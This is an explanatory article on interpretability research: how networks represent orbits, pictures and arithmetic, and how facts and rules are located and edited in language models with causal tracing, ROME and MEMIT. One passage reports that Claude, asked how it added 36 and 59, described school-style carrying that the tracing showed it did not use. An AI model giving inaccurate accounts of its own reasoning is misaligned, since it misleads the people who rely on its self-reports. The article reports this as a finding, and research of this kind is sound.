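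Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the network continued an orbit, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely solved this. With suitable settings, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

Even so, a network that could see 100 earlier positions did not represent the force precisely. The researchers then reduced this number to two, because Newton's laws need no more. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

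next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, with a time step of 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the centre with an acceleration of (−1, 0), which shifts the prediction by (−0.04, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). This matches the true position to three decimal places.

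Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements that define an ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks learned from the same kind of orbits, but the number of positions each could see determined whether it represented Newton's quantities or Kepler's more precisely. The network that saw more positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's rule. The original orbit transformer could see up to 1,000 observations, so it may have learned something closer to Kepler's rule, which a test for forces would miss.

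Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got it wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The original training had only required the networks to distinguish boards that allow different moves.

The success with Newton's law has limits. The simulation in *From Kepler to Newton* kept the star's mass fixed, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the networks could not learn the role of the masses. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. They also needed to know which quantities to probe for, and they did not extract a formula from the network.

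### Networks that draw one picture

The picture experiment shows much more of what happens inside a network. Each network that Kumar and colleagues studied draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. The researchers can also draw each neuron's activity by colouring every pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

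Some of the neurons apply unusual functions to their input, such as the bell-shaped 2e^(−x²) − 1. This function makes symmetry easy to store because it gives the same value for x and −x, such as 0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5. If an early neuron applies it to x, and later neurons receive information about x only through that neuron, the left and right halves of the picture must match. Changing a later weight could then widen a skull's mouth without making it lopsided.

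Alternatively, one group of neurons could draw the left eye and another the right. The skull might look the same, but changing a weight in one group would distort only one eye. The network would then store the two halves separately, with nothing in its weights to keep them alike.

The orderly networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which to keep. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then randomly changed the networks that produced them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared by about the 36th step, long before any of the pictures looked like a skull.

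For comparison, Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered one that did the same calculation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Every training step used all 65,536 pixels with their correct colours. The new network's picture looked identical to the original.

In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appeared in early layers and persisted through the later ones. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output was clearly symmetric, and many neurons had irregular, finely detailed patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In a similar network that drew an apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture or altered several features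 at once.

### How much the pictures prove

These networks are tiny, each learns just one picture, and the paper examines only three pictures in detail. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might store their symmetry once, but they think it might also become more disordered.

The comparison also favours the evolved networks because it tests how the picture changes when a weight is changed. Picbreeder's visitors repeatedly chose among pictures made by randomly changing weights, so networks that responded well to such changes were more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent rewarded networks only for producing the right colours, regardless of how they responded to changes in their weights.

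The trained network might also be orderly in some other basis, as the modular addition networks are. Kumar and colleagues tried principal component analysis, which describes a layer by the directions in which its activity varies most, and the patterns looked only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull stayed recognisable and symmetric, while the trained one became distorted.

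The second test is weaker than it seems, because a random direction mixes many others and would probably look disorderly even if a few well-chosen directions were meaningful. It does show that the evolved network needs no special basis, since any mixture of symmetric patterns is itself symmetric.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment as evidence that a fixed goal contributes to the disorder. Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the original networks. Earle, Kumar and colleagues have since rerun Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, which makes it easier to vary how pictures are chosen (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026).

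### More orderly networks from gradient descent

Two studies from 2026 kept gradient descent and the fixed target picture but changed other parts of the training. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons whose patterns nearly duplicated those of others in the same layer, retraining the network each time. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining patterns were noticeably more symmetric. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

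They scored each network by changing its nonzero weights one at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. With their best training method, 18% to 28% of the pruned networks' weights passed, compared with 57% to 86% for the evolved networks. Networks pruned to the same size by other methods scored zero, so having fewer weights was not enough. The score is a rough guide because a weight that does almost nothing also passes.

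*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for irregular patterns. While the main network learned to draw a butterfly, a second network compressed each neuron's pattern into two numbers and then rebuilt it. The main network's loss increased when the rebuilt pattern was inaccurate, so training favoured patterns that were easy to compress, such as symmetric ones. More neurons developed symmetric patterns, though not from every random starting point. The network also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

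The evidence from the butterfly is mostly visual, but Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a transformer typically took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new questions. Adding the most effective version of the penalty, which acted on the attention weights, reduced this to 8,000 steps. Regular patterns can therefore help a network find a general rule.

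These results count against the claim that clean data is enough for a network to learn a compact rule. The evolved skull network and its trained copy give nearly the same colour at every pixel, so adding more correct pixels would not favour one over the other. Data can only favour a compact rule if the alternatives make more mistakes on it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the network's design and on what else the training rewards. But gradient descent doesn't always produce disorder, since it produced both the networks that represented Newton's force and the more symmetric butterflies.

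## Arithmetic in language models

A network that only draws a skull or only adds modulo 113 can use all its weights for that one task. A language model learns arithmetic from the sums in its training text, and the same weights must also handle recipes, contracts and computer code. It might still learn one addition algorithm, a fixed series of steps that works for every sum, like the column addition taught at school. Or it might learn many partial rules, such as "two even numbers have an even sum", which narrow down the answer without giving it. We could write down a single algorithm and use it to predict the model's answer to any sum, but we would have to list partial rules one by one, and they might not cover every sum.

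Transformers trained only on addition can learn an algorithm for it. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer handled the digits of a sum in parallel streams. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) fully verified the algorithm of a transformer that adds long numbers. Researchers disagree about whether general language models also learn an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into studies that found algorithms and studies that found partial rules.

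### Thousands of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of partial rules. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using questions such as "226 − 68 =". Llama treats each whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once. The search had three steps:

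1. *Find the layers.* The researchers replaced the activity of one attention head or feed-forward layer with its activity on a different question, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. Six attention heads were enough for addition, and the main ones copied the two numbers and the plus sign to the last position. A probe could read the answer there only from layer 16 onwards, so the later feed-forward layers must produce it.
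2. *Find the neurons.* They repeated the swap with single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. This gave 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic operations, with only partial overlap between operations.
3. *Label the neurons.* For a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180", they listed all the questions it covers. They then listed equally many questions on which the neuron did most to raise the right answer's score. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they gave the neuron that label. In this way they labelled 91% of the neurons.

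Here is how such rules could produce an exact answer to 226 − 68. Suppose four rules apply, and each adds one point to every answer it allows:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 158 gets all four points. Without the rule about even numbers, 153 would tie with it.

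To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions the rule covers, and generally fell less on other questions. It did not fall further partly because other rules still raised the right answer's score. Accuracy fell much more when they chose the neurons to match each question. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

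The model's mistakes were harder to explain. The questions it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail on questions that too few rules covered. The matching neurons raised the right answer's score a little less on the questions it got wrong.

The labels are also less strict than the word "rule" suggests. A neuron can get a label even if it misses 40% of the questions that the rule covers, and the researchers chose the possible patterns by eye. Even if many of the 3,200 neurons share a label, this is a long description of one operation compared with the roughly 500 rules in all of MYCIN.

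### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and found that its activity for a number a is close to

helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list in brackets has nine values, and C is a fitted table that translates them into the model's activity. The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, as in the modular addition networks. The period T is how far we count before returning to the start of a circle. The first value, a itself, adds a straight line, and stretching a circle along a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

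To add two numbers, the model would add their positions on each circle. For 36 + 59, that gives:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last row already contains the answer, but as with a large modulus, one circle is not reliable enough, because neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and 180 degrees apart on the circle with period 2. The small circles therefore determine the last digit, and the large circle and the line give the approximate size. The line alone is much too imprecise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the best-fitting line in GPT-J's activity, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while the model got over 80%.

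Researchers tested whether the model uses the helix by giving it a question with the wrong first number, then inserting the activity it produces for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, and inserting a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the standard summary on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

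In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their average activity, the model still answered 80% of the test questions correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with wave formulas, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

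The researchers could not find out how the layers combine two helices into one, which is the central step, although they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The helix of the sum also fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models.

The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gives a wrong number, it is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. Forgotten carries do not appear to explain the answers that were 10 too low, which were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry.

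### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million units, called features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then followed the features that contributed to the answer, and found two main paths:

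| Step | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | About 36 and about 60 | Ends in 6 and ends in 9 |
| Combine them | "Something near 36 plus something near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the answer is 95. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but the answer is still correct as long as the error is below 5. If the estimate were 89, 85 would be closer, and the answer would be exactly 10 too low. This is GPT-J's most common mistake, although nobody has shown that it happens for this reason.

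The path that estimates the sum's size handles each number as a whole, so its estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9 without a separate carrying step.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in school. That method does give 95, but the tracing showed the same two paths as before, so it isn't how Claude computed the answer.

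In a separate test, Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed 9 in both cases, which supports the idea of separate paths. But the new last digits are hard to predict. The 8 could come from 9 + 9, but 6 + 6 would give 2, not 1.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one of them, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore stores this piece of the addition table once and uses it in different contexts.

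Each trace covers only one question, and the substitute model is imperfect. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Partial rules as parts of an algorithm

We should expect to find partial rules even in a model that follows a perfect algorithm, because a single ordinary neuron can't detect a sum. Suppose a neuron receives the two numbers separately and should be active exactly when they add up to 5. Its total input is one amount for the first number, another for the second, and a fixed bias. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same amounts as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs of totals add up to the same number. If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those totals are positive, so at least one of the other two must be positive, and the neuron is also active for a sum of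 4 or 6. A single neuron could detect "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", but detecting every sum that ends in 5 takes more than one.

Many of the partial rules also resemble waves. A rule about remainders repeats at short intervals, and a rule about a range can resemble the peak of a long wave. One addition neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe gives its highest scores to numbers ending in 63 or 64, such as 163, 464 and 963, so its pattern repeats every hundred, like a wave with period 100. Some rules don't fit the helix. One subtraction neuron gives higher scores to multiples of 8, but none of the helix's four circles has that period.

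*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the accounts describe the same mechanism. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer, that write the sum of two numbers into the residual stream. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

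Individually, these neurons look like partial rules. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and another when both numbers are even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were wrongly odd or even, much as 153 caught up with 158 in the invented example. But the 28 neurons also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 group's contributions add up to an arrow pointing at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

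This also partly fills the gap Kantamneni and Tegmark left. Llama's neurons calculate two weighted sums and multiply them, and the trigonometric identities require this kind of multiplication. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, one sum responded to the first number and the other to the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons. For ordinary addition, both sums responded to both numbers, so the step is still not fully described.

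The questions about months show that the model uses these neurons for more than ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out which month comes six months after August by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. A network could instead go round a circle of 12 months, like the small networks that add modulo 113. When the researchers inserted the activity from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. The answer 114 makes sense if the model relies on the six circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on each of them.

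Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, grouped neurons by digit position. They took the neurons that responded most to the last digits and replaced their activity during 347 + 231 = 578 with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573, changing only the last digit. The groups were largely separate but large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer they searched belonged to at least one group.

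The studies tested their accounts in different ways, so the results are not directly comparable:

| Account | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | Switch off the neurons for one kind of rule | Accuracy on the questions it covers falls by 29 points on average |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Replace the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with wave formulas | About 75% of performance remains |
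| Decimal digits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Swap the neurons for one digit in Llama 3 8B | Only that digit changes in 33% to 68.5% of additions |
| Groups by period (Feucht and colleagues) | Keep only 28 neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy falls from 95% to 86% |

In the last experiment, all the other layers were still working normally. The 28 neurons carry out one step, and other neurons have to bring in the numbers and turn the sum into an answer. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers.

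Most of the disagreement is therefore about the level of description. A single neuron follows a partial rule, and a group of neurons with the same period performs one step of an algorithm. In Claude, the size path roughly corresponds to the long periods and the last-digit path to the short ones. The description by periods is much shorter than a list of each neuron's rule, and it explains why the partial rules have the form they do. But it is incomplete, because we would still need the list to predict the effect of removing a neuron that fits none of the waves. The evidence for the 28 neurons also comes from only one model.

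### Larger models and more arithmetic

Further training on general text did not replace the partial rules with something shorter. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, their earliest version with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The model built up its final set of rules gradually, and such rules accounted for most of its accuracy throughout. Size made no obvious difference either. They found the same structure in Llama3-70B, and when Baeumel and colleagues swapped digit neurons in that model, the intended digit changed less often than in the smaller model.

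Models released in 2025 still made mistakes that a reliable algorithm would not. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, and found that all of them added long numbers poorly. Two kinds of mistake made up 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. The model either shifted one number out of line with the other or got a "close carry" wrong, carrying when the digits added up to 9 or failing to carry when they added up to 10. Each close carry seemed to go wrong independently, with a fixed probability. If that probability were 2%, a sum with ten close carries would be right about 82% of the time, and one with fifty about 36% of the time.

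In column addition, carrying is no harder when a column adds up to 10 than when it adds up to 15. A method that estimates the size of the sum would have the most trouble with borderline cases like 10, so these errors are what we would expect if the newer models still rely on estimates. But the test covered only the models' answers, and other mechanisms could produce the same errors.

More arithmetic data doesn't reliably produce a more orderly mechanism. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition. They tested whether a probe could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding. The probe was nearly perfect when the training numbers had up to nine digits, but did little better than guessing when they had up to three, even though the three-digit training covered all of the roughly 500,000 possible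 sums about 1,000 times. Of two runs with one common training method, one learned the general rule late and the other never did.

Fu and colleagues trace the difference to how the model splits numbers into tokens. A number of up to three digits is a single token, and adding such numbers doesn't require remainders. Longer numbers become several tokens of up to three digits each. To add 347,912 and 15,204, the model has to work out 912 + 204 = 1,116, write 116 and carry 1 to the next group. It therefore has to add each group modulo 1,000, which favours circles whose periods divide 1,000.

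Fu and colleagues' probes examined only how the model represents numbers, so they don't show whether fewer neurons do the adding. The results do suggest that the periods depend on the base in which the numbers are written. In models trained on sums in base 15, the probes detected remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In models trained on sums in base 16, whose only prime factor is 2, they detected no clear remainders.

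## Locating and editing rules in language models

A language model can both state and apply many rules. For example, it may give the formula for a geometric mean, describe the calculation in words, or work out a number. If all three abilities depend on the same weights, changing those weights should affect all three. Researchers have studied this with methods first developed for single facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

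### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which measures how much one piece of a model's activity contributes to an answer. It takes three runs, here with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. *Clean run.* The model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
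3. *Restored run.* They keep the noise but reset the activity at one layer and one token's position to its value from the clean run. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

The effect of the restored activity is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P(answer | noisy subject, one state restored) − P(answer | noisy subject)

If noise lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one state raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4. Repeating the restoration for every layer and position maps where the answer can be recovered.

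In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

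### Rewriting a fact

They tested this conclusion with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one table of weights in a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k* is the layer's internal activity for the subject, and the value is the layer's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weights so that k* produces v*:

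new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The table C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and including it keeps the damage to other memories small. Some damage is still unavoidable when keys overlap. Suppose we leave C out, all keys have length 1, and another subject's key has an overlap of 0.3 with the Space Needle's. The output for that subject shifts by 30% of the full change.

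ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every test on GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4% of tests that reworded the prompt. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks, so changing a single fact can take two edits.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used a later method, MEMIT, to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once. The model then gave the right answer for 96.7% of them, compared with 21.0% when ROME inserted them one after another. MEMIT divides each change among layers 3 to 8, because smaller changes to each layer do less harm. It puts the new facts in these layers regardless of where training stored the old ones.

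### Why a good place to edit need not be where the fact was

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts and found that the layers with the largest tracing effects were also good layers to edit. Hase and colleagues made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of these facts, the largest tracing effects were in layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

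The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little other variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Success varied more in these tests, and the tracing results still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

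They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly proposed that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new answer but is little evidence of where the old one was stored.

### Rules in three forms

Meng and colleagues had not studied numerical or logical knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied tracing to 200 rules of mathematics and physics. Each rule appeared as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. For the geometric mean, the prompts were "The formula for the geometric mean of a and b is", "The geometric mean can be described as" and "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is". The researchers added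 noise to the rule's name and measured how much of the answer's probability they could recover at each layer.

In all four models, the strongest effects were at the last token of the rule's name, but the layers differed between forms:

| Model | Layers with the strongest effect for formulas and descriptions | Layers with the strongest effect for numerical instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2–4 | 13–15 |
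| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | about 3–5 | about 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | about 7–9 | about 15–16 |

Wang and colleagues therefore split the edit into two updates, one to the early layers for the formula and description together, and one to the middle layers for the numerical instance. Both use MEMIT's method of writing keys and values.

In one test, they changed the geometric mean of a and b from √(a × b) to √(a + b). The edit used the new formula, the description "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers" and one instance, √(16 + 9) = 5. (The true geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 12.) GPT-J's answers changed as follows:

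| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for a and b | a × b | √(a + b) |
| Description in words | Square root of the product | Square root of the sum |
| Result for 12 and 13 | 12 × 13 = 156 | √(12 + 13) = √25 = 5 |

The last row is weak evidence that the model applied the rule to new numbers. The model put 12 and 13 in the right places, but 12 + 13 equals 16 + 9, so it had already seen the answer 5 during the edit. A second example is more convincing. The researchers took the law of refraction, n₁ × sin θ₁ = n₂ × sin θ₂, and replaced both multiplications with subtractions. For n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the altered rule gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.2 − 0.2, so the answer is 0.2, while the true law gives 0.625. The edited model answered 0.2. But when the researchers slightly reworded their request for the formula, the model produced one that matched neither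 the old law nor the new one.

The edits also affected related concepts. When asked how to calculate the *arithmetic* mean, the edited model discussed the geometric mean. This could be the interference that overlapping keys produce, since the two names share a word and have similar meanings. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues tested edits to concept definitions and found that existing methods performed poorly on reasoning about related concepts.

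### Where the gains came from

Wang and colleagues used two main measures, and an AI model graded the answers. Instance portability is how often the edited model applies the altered rule correctly to numbers, and rule understanding is how consistently the change appears in all three forms. The strongest competing method put the altered rule in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Averaged over the four models, the two-part edit beat it by 13.91 percentage points on portability and 50.19 on understanding.

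Most of the second gain does not depend on the choice of layers. The rival methods received one form of the rule at a time, while the two-part edit received all three. Wang and colleagues also tested versions that received all three forms but organised the updates differently, and these separate the two influences. For Qwen2-7B, the results were:

| Edit | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
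|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All three forms, in the same layers | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| All three forms, instances in the middle layers | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| The same, with one shared update for formula and description | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Supplying all three forms (a new formula, description and worked example) raised rule understanding by about 63 points, and everything else added about 5. A model that has received each form separately will reproduce all three more often, whether or not anything connects them in its weights.

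The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rule. Moving the instance update to the middle layers raised portability by about 13 points in Qwen2-7B and 5 in LLaMA-3-8B. The middle layers therefore seem to be a better place to edit instances, although this version also used two groups of layers instead of one, which may have reduced interference between the updates. Editing formulas in the middle layers and instances in the early ones would be a better test of whether the location matters.

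### Whether the model stores the forms separately

Wang and colleagues interpret their tracing results to mean that a rule is not stored in one place and that different layers support its different forms. The evidence for separate storage is weaker than their interpretation suggests.

Restoring activity shows where useful information passes through the model, which may not be where the weights store the rule. For example, an early layer might only combine "geometric" and "mean" into one concept. Restoring its activity would recover the formula even if a later layer's weights linked the concept to the formula.

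Completing a formula requires the model to recall a few symbols, while working out a numerical instance requires it to retrieve the rule, apply it to numbers and produce the result. These extra steps could also cause a difference in layers, even if both tasks used the same stored rule.

The position of the strongest effects makes this more plausible. In "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is", the numbers come after the rule's name. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions, so the activity at "mean" is the same whatever numbers follow. The peak in effects at that position, in the middle layers, therefore can't reflect the calculation itself, but it could reflect information about the rule that later positions retrieve when they start to calculate. That would fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that GPT-J adds numbers in layers 14 to 18.

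The sample also has problems. Hase and colleagues traced only facts that GPT-J completed correctly. But Wang and colleagues traced all 200 rules, although GPT-J can get a numerical instance wrong even before any edit, as it did with 12 and 13. If a model doesn't know an answer, it gives that answer little probability, so there is little for noise to remove or restoration to recover. The 1,000 tracing examples for each form were the same 200 prompts repeated five times, so they provide no more evidence than the 200 alone.

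A better test of separate storage would change the weights for one form only and then measure the others. If editing only the formula also made the model calculate with the new rule, the two forms would have to share something. MEMIT's low scores when given one form at a time show that changes often fail to carry over to the others, but they don't show that the original forms were separate, because an edit may write a new answer that bypasses the old rule.

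### How far a located circuit depends on the search

Tracing examines one state at a time. Circuit discovery extends the idea to the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. It estimates how much each connection affects the answer, averages the estimates over many examples and keeps the most important connections. The result is often called "the circuit" for a task, though a task may have more than one.

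Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. They drew new samples from the same examples, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three language tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared about 72. Rewording the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

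Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average, even when measured exactly. Faster approximations increased the variation. Circuits also changed with the strength of the noise added to the subject, which every noise-based tracing study has to choose. Wang and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J, while Hase and colleagues used 0.094.

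*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analyst's choices more systematically. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.04 or less. Early layers dominated 47.9% of the circuits, late layers 43.6%, and middle layers 8.5%.

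Some of this disagreement arose because different settings produced circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, they included different parts of the model in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The search therefore found something real, but two competent analysts could still easily disagree about where it was. The study covers only one model and one task, but a claim that formulas depend on early layers and calculations on middle ones still needs checking under several settings.

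### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying rule in which the next token after "A B C D … A B C" is D. They searched for circuits separately with rare and common tokens, repeated each search three times, and obtained 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections.

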